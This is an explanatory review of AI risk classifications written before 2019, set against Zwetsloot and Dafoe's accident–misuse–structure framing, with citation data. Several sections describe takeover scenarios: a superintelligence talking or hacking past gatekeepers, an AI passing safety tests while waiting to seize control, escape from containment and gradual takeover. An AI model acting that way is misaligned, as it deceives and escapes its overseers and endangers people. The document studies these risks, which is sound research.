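# How classifications of AI risk written before 2019 were received, compared with the accident–misuse–structure framing

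## What did the 2019 article say, and what counts as uptake?

A pathway classification sorts the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm by their cause, by the stage at which things go wrong, or by the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Philosophers, computer scientists and students of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects) published several between 2011 and 2018. In 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short commentary by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe for readers in national security, divided the risks into accidents, misuse and structure.

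Several things could explain a difference in reception between the 2019 article and earlier classifications of AI risk. The earlier classifications mostly appeared in scholarly outlets, unlike the 2019 article. Several of them dealt with superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The terms "accident", "misuse" and "structure" are also easier to remember than a long taxonomy, and policy readers may have expected a different kind of document. These explanations are hard to separate because the 2019 article differed from its predecessors in all of these respects at once.

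Five authors or pairs of authors wrote the earlier classifications: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum; Kaj Sotala, who works on AI safety; and Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study global catastrophes. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Yampolskiy said he believed nobody before him had tried to systematically classify the pathways to malevolent AI.

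| Author | Year | Discipline | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2011 | Philosophy | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, a journal |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Philosophy | Oxford University Press (the book *Superintelligence*) |
| Yampolskiy | 2015, 2016 | Computer science | Preprint, then a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |
| Barrett and Baum | 2017 | Risk analysis | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* |
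| Sotala | 2018 | AI safety research | Chapter in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (CRC Press) |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | 2018 | Existential-risk research | *AI & Society*, a journal |

### The argument of the 2019 article

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published the article on 11 February 2019. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale at the time, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote with governments in mind. They counted nearly 20 national AI plans, the US Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI, and many of the new initiatives had a mandate to mitigate risks. They feared that officials would consider too few problems and too few remedies.

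The 2019 article first defines misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Its examples are deepfakes used for political disruption or phishing, and drones used as mobile bombs. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. People who worry about misuse discuss whether someone should review AI research before publication, and how to keep powerful systems away from unethical actors. People who worry about accidents try to make systems interpretable, so that humans have some insight into what the algorithm is doing, and robust, so that an error or a new circumstance doesn't cause a catastrophe.

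Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both views consider only the last step of a causal chain. After a harm, analysts identify the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and policymakers focus on that step, with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprit. The chain is often much longer, so this approach misses earlier points at which a government could have intervened.

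Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the war's outbreak and scope. Mobilisation depended on interlocking train schedules, so a government had to decide quickly and could not mobilise partially. That was dangerous in a crisis where, many argue, most states were acting defensively and under uncertainty. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. They use the example only to show a possible mechanism, and it would be weak evidence that the mechanism is common.

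The article uses "structure" as social scientists do, to mean the environment and incentives within which people act, rather than any one person's choices. Structural risk is harm that arises from the environment and incentives that AI shapes, or that shape AI. The article treats these two directions of influence separately.

The article's fullest example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each state keeping a secure second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and allow retaliation. AI might help a rival collect and process enough data to track missiles, submarines and command systems that were previously safe. A state that fears for its retaliatory force has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would then have raised the chance of war, even if the war involved no AI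 system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the scenario's plausibility "remains to be seen". They also suggest that AI may favour attackers over defenders in cyberspace, which would push states to break into each other's networks pre-emptively. Outside security, AI may help big companies move towards monopoly, make it attractive to replace workers with capital, or erode privacy by making data cheaper to collect and sell.

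In the opposite direction, structure affects AI through the pressures on people who build and deploy it. The article's domestic example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. For the international case, it quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. Officials like him know that such weapons can fail but may still feel unable to do without them. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve this pressure by setting rules that bind every competitor, but states have no higher authority to do the same for them.

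A counterfactual test unites all these cases. Someone taking the misuse perspective asks what would have happened if a malicious person had had other motives or less access, and someone taking the accident perspective asks what would have happened if an engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. In both, a change in a single agent could reduce the risk considerably. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would barely affect the level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

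Whether a case passes the test depends on which agent one varies and by how much. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, for example, a leader who will not strike first under any circumstances lowers the risk considerably, even though the incentives around him are unchanged. The test therefore seems better at separating ways of looking at an event than at sorting events into categories, and the article uses it that way. It describes structure as a perspective that should "complement" the other two, and says that existing structures may cause harms that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. A crash can be an accident and also have structural causes. The subtitle, however, lists accidents, misuse and structure as if they were items of the same kind, so a reader who remembers only the subtitle will think of them as three separate categories.

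The article recommends that AI policy involve social scientists and historians, who are used to explaining how wars or segregation come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. It also recommends putting more effort into collective norms and institutions, since a single company or country cannot remove a pressure that its competitors keep up. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival states can sometimes build such norms and institutions.

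### Where the accident–misuse split came from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe present only one of the three terms, structure, as their own contribution. They describe the division into misuse and accidents as already "a prevailing approach in the field", which they see in introductory discussions and in comments by scholars and journalists. They name no earlier classification in the text, whether Yampolskiy's or any other in the table.

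The vocabulary goes back at least to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of a preliminary investigation from about 2015, Open Philanthropy warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". It recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a detailed discussion with particular attention to one kind of accident risk, which places much of the book under accidents. Open Philanthropy also raised the nuclear worry, suggesting that deterrence relationships might become unstable if one country expected another to gain AI that could manage military strategy. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the organisation, thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy placed it under "peace, security, and privacy", next to surveillance and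 cyberattacks, because it had no category for incentives.

In a 2016 essay for the same organisation with the same main title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky turned the two phrases into labelled classes. His "misuse risks" concern enormously powerful technology in the hands of authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seekers. His "accident risks" concern goal-directed systems that behave harmfully because the programmers specified something other than what they meant, because the system fails to notice that its circumstances have changed, or because of some other technical fault. A third class, "other risks", covers changes that come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or misuse, such as automation that worsens inequality and employment.

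So a three-part division existed three years before the Lawfare article, and its third part partly overlaps with structural risk. Karnofsky expected the risks in this third part to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others, and he was tentatively less inclined to work on them. His essay places competitive pressure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe later made central, under accidents, because institutions racing to deploy powerful systems may take too few precautions. In effect, Zwetsloot and Dafoe replaced a residual class about economic change with a claim about causes that also applies to accidents and misuse. Nothing in their article indicates that they had Karnofsky's essay in mind.

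Two technical and policy papers then each covered one half of the split. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design a practical AI system badly. This is narrower than the 2019 definition because the harm has to come from a mistake in building the system, such as a wrong objective function (the quantity that a learning system tries to maximise), carelessness about the learning process, or another implementation error. Zwetsloot and Dafoe require only that the behaviour be unintended. Misuse comes up only briefly near the end of the 2016 paper, under the name "Abuse", in a list of neighbouring problems that also includes privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues were defining a research field for machine-learning engineers,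 so they did not need a complete classification of risks.

Two years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) covered the misuse half in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only cases in which someone deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine the security of others. They contrasted this with the AI safety literature, which in their account deals with unintended harm. They explicitly excluded "system-level threats" that come from the interaction of actors who mean no harm, such as a race to the bottom on safety between competing groups, or conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. They still called these threats real, important and urgent. Dafoe, one of the report's 26 authors, wrote about them with Zwetsloot a year later, which makes this passage the closest thing in print to a direct precursor of the structural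 perspective.

Writers had not agreed on the boundary between the two older terms by then. Brundage and colleagues call algorithmic bias an unintentional form of misuse, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it accidental. The terms had also reached a general audience. *Killer Robots and the Many Ways in Which AI Could Go Wrong* (Lantz, 2017), an online introduction for engineers and business readers, repeated Open Philanthropy's three headings and explained accident risk with the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Lantz called the third heading a "dumping ground" and proposed "human response risks" as a better name. Pieces like hers support the remark that the split was common in introductory discussions.

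The people behind these papers formed a small circle. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, both advised Open Philanthropy and co-wrote the 2016 and 2018 papers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2018 report, among other colleagues. Yampolskiy and Dafoe both took part in the February 2017 Oxford workshop that led to the 2018 report, and both signed it. The report cites Bostrom's 2014 book and a magazine article by Yampolskiy on cybersecurity, but not Yampolskiy's taxonomy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had therefore probably heard of the people whose earlier classifications the 2019 article does not discuss. But sharing a byline with two dozen others is weak evidence of having read their papers.

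### Four kinds of uptake and how to measure them

"Uptake" covers four things, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on another. The easiest to count is citation, where a later work names the scheme as a source. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper on MIT FutureTech's database of risks extracted from published frameworks, lists Yampolskiy's taxonomy with 116 citations, the fifth-highest among the papers it identified.

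To use a scheme as a tool, a later author has to do more with it, such as sort cases by it or build on it. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) takes its list of dangers from the taxonomies of Yampolskiy, Turchin, Bostrom, and Brundage and colleagues, and proposes going through the pathways one by one, looking for a rule that would close each or make it less likely. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) applies Yampolskiy's grid, which covers AI in general, to machine learning.

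Later work can also adopt a scheme's categories, with or without a citation. One framework reviewed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has four risk areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. These look like the 2019 categories with accidents split into misalignment and mistakes. Courses can spread a scheme too. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on AI safety, included the Lawfare article in its curriculum, and students who learned the three terms there may use them without citing anyone.

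These kinds of uptake reinforce one another. *The AI risk repository* explains that it based its own causal scheme on Yampolskiy's taxonomy because the taxonomy was simple and comprehensive, defined its categories well enough, and was highly cited. Since the citations helped lead to this use, treating the two as independent signs of merit partly double-counts the same evidence.

Citation counts alone would mislead in this comparison, mostly to the disadvantage of the 2019 article. The large citation databases developed around journals, conference proceedings and books, and they cover commentary on websites poorly. Such commentary also often credits sources by hyperlink, sometimes without naming them in the text. The line between commentary and research is not fixed either, since the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists the 2019 Lawfare article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, among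 its research papers. Yampolskiy's preprint appeared more than three years earlier, so it has had longer to gather citations. A citation count also gives a passing mention in a list of references the same weight as a paper that bases its whole method on the scheme.

Official reports pose a different difficulty because they often list categories of risk without citing a source. An official may have learned the categories from a briefing, a course, a conversation or an earlier government document. Citations would not show any influence that happened in these ways.

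Comparing categories can't fill the gap, because a document can speak of accidents and misuse without drawing on the 2019 framing. Yampolskiy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) had already summed up the more likely causes of dangerous AI as deliberate action ("on purpose"), side effects of poor design ("engineering mistakes") and the influence of a system's surroundings ("environment"). The first two are very close to misuse and accident. A government paper with those two categories could owe them to Yampolskiy, to Karnofsky, to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, or to nobody, since people distinguish deliberate harm from accidental harm in every field where things go wrong.

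The word "structural" is better evidence, especially where it appears with the other two. The full title of Kilian (2024), *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, continues with "structural risk dynamics", and the use of all three terms is unlikely to be a coincidence. A forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, says openly that most of its points draw on Zwetsloot and Dafoe. But "structural" is easily confused with "systemic", which recent official reports use for risk from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy. Mass unemployment would count as both. Structural risk can also arise among a handful of governments, through the incentives that a technology creates for them, as the railway timetables of 1914 show. A report that lists systemic risks has therefore not necessarily taken up the idea of structure.

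## How did earlier writers classify the ways AI could become dangerous?

Some earlier schemes list the causes that make an AI system dangerous, others trace the events that would lead to a catastrophe, and one sorts catastrophes by how advanced the AI is at the time. Most concern far more powerful systems than the self-driving cars and deepfakes in the 2019 article, so a scheme may lack one of that article's categories only because its author had a narrower subject.

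### Sorting by cause

AI is a minor topic in the earliest of the classifications, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which covers the ways true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these harms in two ways, by six modes in which information travels and by six groups of effects, plus a mixed entry for embarrassment. The modes include specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, and general ideas, such as using nuclear fission to power a bomb. The effects range from arming an enemy to spoiling a football match for someone who planned to watch the repeat.

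One of Bostrom's entries is the "artificial intelligence hazard", a computer-related risk that comes mainly from "the cognitive sophistication of the program" rather than the machinery it controls at the outset. He contrasts it with a robot hazard, such as an autonomous vehicle that can launch missiles on its own initiative. His example of an AI hazard is a superintelligence that can communicate with its human gatekeepers only through text. It might talk or hack its way out, then get people or machines to act for it in the outside world. He thought an AI would have to be very advanced before its ingenuity alone posed a significant threat, so the entry excludes all the AI of 2011 and much of what people now mean by AI risk.

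Other entries more closely resemble the categories of accident and misuse, though Bostrom wrote them for computer systems in general. An "information infrastructure failure hazard" is the risk that a system malfunctions, either accidentally or because someone attacks it. An "information infrastructure misuse hazard" is the risk that a system works as specified but serves a harmful purpose, as when a worse government inherits its predecessor's database. He also described a borderline case, an email program that makes it too easy to send a reply to everyone in the address book. It's unclear whether such a program meets its specification, and debatable how much of the blame its designers and users each deserve. Later writers on AI have also had trouble separating accidents from misuse.

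Bostrom's typology also covers rivalry. A "competitiveness hazard" arises when a competitor gains information and becomes stronger, even if the competitor means no harm. In discussing military research, Bostrom argues that a country with a comfortable lead may be better off slowing down, because its inventions leak and a faster pace may only mean that both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. Zwetsloot and Dafoe later applied this kind of reasoning about incentives between states to AI. Bostrom applied it to weapons such as the fission bomb, and it does not appear in his entry on AI.

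Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a narrower subject and names three ways a superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe. In perverse instantiation, the AI achieves its goal as worded, but in a way that defeats its makers' intention. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In infrastructure profusion, it turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, such as computers that work on a mathematical conjecture. Mind crime is harm inside the AI's own computations, as when it creates conscious simulations of people to study them and then mistreats or deletes them. All three are accidents by the 2019 definition, since the makers did not intend the harm. The book also discusses races between rival projects in a later chapter, but does not list them as a failure mode.

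Yampolskiy began his taxonomy by quoting the 2011 definition of an AI hazard and asking how an AI becomes hazardous. He answered with a grid that sorts cases by cause and by whether the system becomes dangerous before or after deployment. Three of the causes are external: someone's deliberate action, a side effect of poor design, and the system's surroundings. The fourth is internal and covers changes the system makes to itself. He gave several examples for each of the eight cells.

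| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | A military builds robot soldiers, or a programmer sabotages the code | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | Astronomers extract a complete AI from a signal sent by extraterrestrials | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own as it grows |
| **After deployment** | A hacker flips a sign, so that an AI for curing cancer maximises the number of cases | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly | An AI passes every safety test for years while it waits to take over |

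The "Environment" column is the one most likely to mislead readers who know the 2019 article, which associates the word with incentives. Yampolskiy uses it for miscellaneous physical and informational surroundings, including signals from space, flipped bits, a random search through the space of possible minds, uploads of animal brains, and junk DNA that someone compiles and runs as code. He does not list markets or rival states in this column. He considers a flipped bit highly unlikely to matter but includes it because its probability isn't zero.

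The grid covers an unusually wide range of AI, from computer viruses and drones to superintelligence, and Yampolskiy counts unemployment as a mild danger. He doesn't claim that the cells are mutually exclusive. A flaw may enter both before and after deployment, and most problems could go in more than one cell, so he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. For a self-improving AI, he found the line between the two stages so blurred that he suggested replacing it with the point at which the system exceeds human intelligence.

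Some of his placements are surprising. He classifies an AI that the Islamic State correctly builds to enforce Sharia law as a mistake, because the West would consider it malevolent, and he adds that the same holds in reverse for a Western AI that enforces liberal democracy. Neither case involves an engineering mistake, since the makers got what they wanted and the objections come from other people. He also classifies a user's thoughtless but disastrous order as a mistake, where a different author might have chosen misuse.

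Yampolskiy's main thesis is that the most important problem is AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose, which falls in his column for deliberate action. Most AI safety work at the time dealt with poor design instead. A malicious designer can also build in every other kind of flaw, so in his view such a system is the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against. He also thought this focus helped in debates with critics of AI safety research. They often say that the predicted dangers are side effects of a particular implementation and may never appear, but that objection doesn't apply to a system someone builds to do harm.

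The point about flaws shows that the worst deliberate design is at least as bad as the worst mistake. Which problem matters more also depends on how often people would try to build dangerous AI and how often well-meaning engineers fail, and Yampolskiy estimates neither. His best evidence is that militaries were already funding drones and cyber weapons. He says that most AI researchers had military funding and that armies could remove humans from the decision to kill whenever they liked, but he doesn't ask what pushes a military to do so. His account of the cause stops at the builder's deliberate act, which fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that analysts look only at the last step in the causal chain.

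### Sorting by the events that lead to catastrophe

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), Barrett and Baum borrowed the fault tree from engineering to show which causes must occur together, something a list of causes leaves open. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the nuclear industry developed fault trees to analyse the causes of system failures. The analyst writes the bad outcome at the top and the events that could cause it below. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. An analyst can use the finished tree to find the smallest combinations of events that would produce the outcome, and to calculate its probability if the probabilities of the individual events are known.

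Barrett and Baum wanted to know what would have to happen for a superintelligence to seize control from humanity and cause a catastrophe, and where people could intervene. They considered only one kind of AI. Humans build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, it produces successively more intelligent AIs, and the result gains what Bostrom called decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The catastrophe then requires six conditions at once:

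$$\text{catastrophe} = (P \land S \land C) \land (H \land G \land D)$$

The first bracket covers how the AI gains power. Self-improvement must be able to produce superintelligence (P), people must create a seed AI (S), and containment must fail (C). The second covers what the AI does with its power. Human attempts to make its goals safe must fail (H), the AI must not make its own goals safe (G), and it must not be deterred from acting on them (D). Because AND gates join the conditions, removing any one prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum add five kinds of intervention to the tree: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and other AIs that keep it in check.

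Accidents and something like misuse appear lower in the tree, among five reasons why developers might fail to make the AI's goals safe. An OR gate joins the five, so any one is enough. The developers may make no attempt. Their theory may be wrong, as when they choose a harmless-looking goal such as playing good chess and the AI hoards the world's resources to play better. They may implement a sound theory badly, through a coding error or a hardware glitch. An adversary may interfere, which can mean a rogue member of the team, a competing team, "a misguided governing body" or another AI. This class is broader than malicious use and includes people who mean well. The fifth reason is a catch-all for any other cause. The five reasons apply to each of three kinds of attempt (mathematical proof before launch, training while the AI improves itself, and anything else), and each failure can come before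 or during the self-improvement, so this part of the tree ends in 30 entries.

Barrett and Baum's model has no separate entry for competition between developers. They mention a race between AI projects once, as a reason someone might prefer a method that allows an earlier launch. Competition would make several conditions in the model more likely, since a hurried team may skip both containment and safety work. Someone could add it to the model as an influence on many entries, but it would be awkward to draw as a single event.

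Barrett and Baum did not know whether safety measures before launch and measures during self-improvement are alternatives or are both necessary, so they labelled that gate "AND/OR?". They are also inconsistent about containment. They first write that it fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, then say that both must fail. Only the second version makes sense, because a well-contained superintelligence has no decisive advantage. The difference would affect any probabilities calculated from the tree. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, "or" gives a probability of 75 per cent and "and" gives 25 per cent. The paper contains no numbers because Barrett and Baum thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

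*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, by Sotala, starts from an objection to the usual story of AI catastrophe. In that story, a research group develops an AI with general intelligence, which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Critics point out that a story that requires so many specific things to happen is unlikely to come true as told. Sotala agreed, but answered that there are many such stories and that any one of them could end in disaster. He asked what different routes could make an AI with general intelligence powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

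Six independent conditions with even odds all hold less than 2 per cent of the time, while three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 27 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster. These figures are illustrations, and the second is too high if the routes share causes. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a blog post that preceded the chapter, Sotala (2016) said that its four routes to a decisive advantage did not exclude one another. All four also require someone to develop a capable AI. "Disjunctive" therefore means that things can go wrong in several ways, not that those ways are statistically independent.

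*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala's summary for a general audience, describes the classification's five dimensions. A scenario combines one or more options from each dimension.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of advantage the AI gains | Decisive; major |
| How capable it is before it stops cooperating | Anywhere from very low to very high |
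| Where its capability comes from | Rapid gains by a single AI; gains by many AIs together; a few crucial capabilities; a gradual shift of power to AI |
| How it becomes autonomous | It escapes; someone releases it; it stays confined but is effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | One; several |

Sotala's scheme also covers AIs that never take over the world, because it distinguishes a major strategic advantage from a decisive one. He defines a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious damage on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI that killed hundreds of millions of people before someone stopped it would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. So would an AI that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack. He adds that a smaller catastrophe could weaken institutions and make coordination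 harder, leaving the world less able to handle the next AI that gets out of control.

An AI could have a major advantage without being superintelligent. Sotala names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as crucial capabilities, any of which might be enough even if the AI were mediocre at everything else. The skill it would need depends on the defences it meets. Such capabilities could appear at any level between narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and full superintelligence. Sotala says in his abstract that previous work had focused only on superintelligent AI. Barrett and Baum did, but Yampolskiy's grid includes drones and viruses, which are not superintelligent.

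Sotala considers both misuse and competition when he explains how an AI could become autonomous. He gives five reasons its owners might release it deliberately: economic benefit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, for example when the owner is close to death. In his "gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems because doing so benefits them. They know the risk, but by then too much depends on the systems for them to take those functions back. Because this scenario involves no malicious person and doesn't depend on an engineer's mistake, it resembles the cases that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would soon call structural, though Sotala classifies it as a gradual shift in power.

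He applies similar reasoning to the AIs themselves. In the "wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems with goals that conflict with human values. Each system acts against humanity early, despite poor odds, because it expects a more capable rival to appear and its odds to worsen if it waits. The competitors create this incentive for each other. But they are machines with their own plans, and a government in 2019 would have found little in this scenario to act on.

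### Sorting by level of development

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, asked what catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the end of civilisation, are possible at each level of AI's development, and at whom society should direct preventive measures. They thought public debate had concentrated on mild risks such as unemployment and on an extinction scenario in which a superintelligence pursues an arbitrary goal like making paperclips. They wanted to cover the risks between these extremes, and identified several dozen scenarios.

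One axis of their grid is the AI's power, which they expect to grow over time. It runs from narrow AI, through "young AI" that is around or slightly above human level and still has to fight for its survival, to "mature AI" that has taken over the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy. These three ages are divided into eight levels. The other axis is agency, meaning whose decision or failure causes the catastrophe, and it has ten columns. Most of the 80 cells are empty. With near-future robots, human error might be a wrong command to a robotic army, "human terror" a swarm of small killer drones, and "rational" risk-taking the early adoption of an untested system. At the level of an AI that rules the Earth, the examples include the paperclip maximiser, an AI that people deliberately made evil, and a cold war between two AIs.

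Turchin and Denkenberger say at the start that they will not discuss technological unemployment, but their grid includes a cell for "AI-driven unemployment". They also aim for an exhaustive taxonomy while admitting that it probably omits some of the most serious scenarios. They attempt it anyway to keep "orphaned" risks in view. These are risks that someone once described but that current research ignores, either because other risks are more fashionable or because groups of researchers are in conflict.

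Turchin and Denkenberger's classification is the only one of the earlier classifications late enough to look back on most of the others, which they treat as partial versions of the same project. They call Yampolskiy's grid a similar matrix "with lower resolution". They credit Barrett and Baum with combining the ways AI can fail and the ways protective measures can fail, and they take from Sotala the idea that an AI might gain a decisive advantage without improving itself. The remark about resolution is fair for the stages, since their grid has eight levels where Yampolskiy's has two. But the two grids sort causes by different criteria. Yampolskiy separates causes inside the machine from causes outside it, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger ask which agent is responsible, because that determines whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI.

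The question about agents led Turchin and Denkenberger to a category that Yampolskiy's grid lacks. They started from an existing division of dangerous agents into "errors" and "terrors", which is close to accident and misuse. They added people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal profit, and harms that result from several agents interacting, such as arms races. They explain that perfectly rational agents can lock themselves into a Nash equilibrium, where none gains by changing course alone, even though all would be better off if they changed together. They write that measures that affect all of society, like regulation, may prevent such outcomes, "but not by regulation of any one agent".

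That is very nearly the counterfactual test Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to define structural risk about a year later. But Turchin and Denkenberger gave the idea only a few sentences and a column, and their general advice conflicts with it. They accept that accidents usually combine failures at several levels, from missing regulation to a careless operator, but hold that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate there. For the 2018 crash of Uber's self-driving car, for example, they recommend better recognition of pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the same crash to argue that analysts should look past the immediate cause to the competitive pressure behind it.

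Competition also appears in Turchin and Denkenberger's individual scenarios. They suggest that cheap drones could set off an arms race and an accidental war, though they think drones are more likely to destabilise the world than to destroy it by themselves. They also consider a nuclear weapons control system that malfunctions or picks a dangerous plan. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry about deterrence differs because it arises even if every system works.

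Turchin and Denkenberger also estimate how close a race to general AI would be. They assume that about 100 teams are spread evenly over two years, so successive teams would succeed roughly seven days apart. The number of teams is an order-of-magnitude guess, and nothing supports the even spacing. They think the gap could shrink to hours, because the leader's launch may provoke its rival to start a system that isn't ready. This is effectively a structural mechanism, although they don't call it one and use it mainly to explain why several AIs might take off at once and fight.

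### Which of the 2019 categories did the earlier schemes contain?

Accidents fit into every scheme, and misuse fits into most, though Barrett and Baum, like Sotala, treat misuse as a step toward catastrophe rather than a class of risk. Competitive pressure is less common. Only Turchin and Denkenberger give it its own category within a classification of AI risks. Sotala comes closest among the others, by including competitive reasons for releasing an AI.

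In the table below, a category counts as present if a reader could place a case of that kind in the scheme without adding a heading. The last column covers only competitive pressure, which is one part of structural risk.

| Scheme | Accidents | Misuse | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Information Hazards* | Yes: infrastructure failure | Yes: infrastructure misuse | Partly: competitiveness hazard, which he does not apply to AI |
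| *Superintelligence*, failure modes | Yes: all three | No | No: a separate chapter discusses races |
| Yampolskiy | Yes: "by mistake" | Yes: "on purpose" | No |
| Barrett and Baum | Yes: failures of theory and implementation | Partly: interference by an adversary | No: one remark about a race |
| Sotala | Yes: escape through a technical weakness | Partly: release for criminal or terrorist reasons | Partly: release for competitive reasons |
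| Turchin and Denkenberger | Yes: human error, and an AI's own errors | Yes: "human terror", and AI aligned with malevolent people | Yes: interaction of agents |

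## How have academic researchers cited and used these classifications?

### Citation counts

*The AI risk repository* includes a table of the 20 most cited works in its database, ranked by their Google Scholar totals on 21 November 2025. Yampolskiy's taxonomy is the only classification in the table written before 2019. It ranks 17th with 138 citations, and its average of 15 a year is the lowest of the 20. The most cited work, with 1,106 citations, is *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

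He ranked much higher in an earlier version of the table, dated 28 May 2024. He was fifth then with 122 citations, or 116 according to the text of the same preprint. Over the next 18 months he gained 16, about 11 a year. Several newer works overtook him, including *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) and *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, a systematic review by McLean and colleagues (2023). Everitt and colleagues' *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which the reviewers added after the first count, also ranks above him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can.)

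Two other works are useful for comparison because they are also fairly old. *The Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence* by Wirtz and colleagues (2020) is about AI in public administration. *Managing the ethical and risk implications of rapid advances in artificial intelligence*, a conference paper by Meek and colleagues (2016), appeared in the same year as the workshop version of Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

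| Work | Subject | Citations, May 2024 | Citations, November 2025 | Average per year, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Language models | 644 | 1,106 | 277 |
| Wirtz and colleagues, 2020 | AI in public administration | 209 | 310 | 62 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Catastrophic risks | 71 | 225 | 113 |
| McLean and colleagues, 2023 | AGI | 87 | 199 | 100 |
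| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | AGI safety | Not yet in the database | 164 | 23 |
| Yampolskiy, 2016 | Pathways to dangerous AI | 122 | 138 | 15 |
| Meek and colleagues, 2016 | Ethics and risks of AI | 38 | Outside the top 20 | Outside the top 20 |

These comparisons are rough because the papers differ in age. An older paper has had longer to collect citations, but its yearly average includes years when far fewer people wrote about AI risk. All but five of the database's 74 documents appeared after 2020. Both tables also divide Yampolskiy's total by nine, although they are 18 months apart, so the rise in his average from 14 to 15 doesn't show how quickly he has been cited recently. He does respectably against works of a similar age. In 2024 he had three times as many citations as Meek and colleagues, and by late 2025 he was only 26 citations behind Everitt and colleagues.

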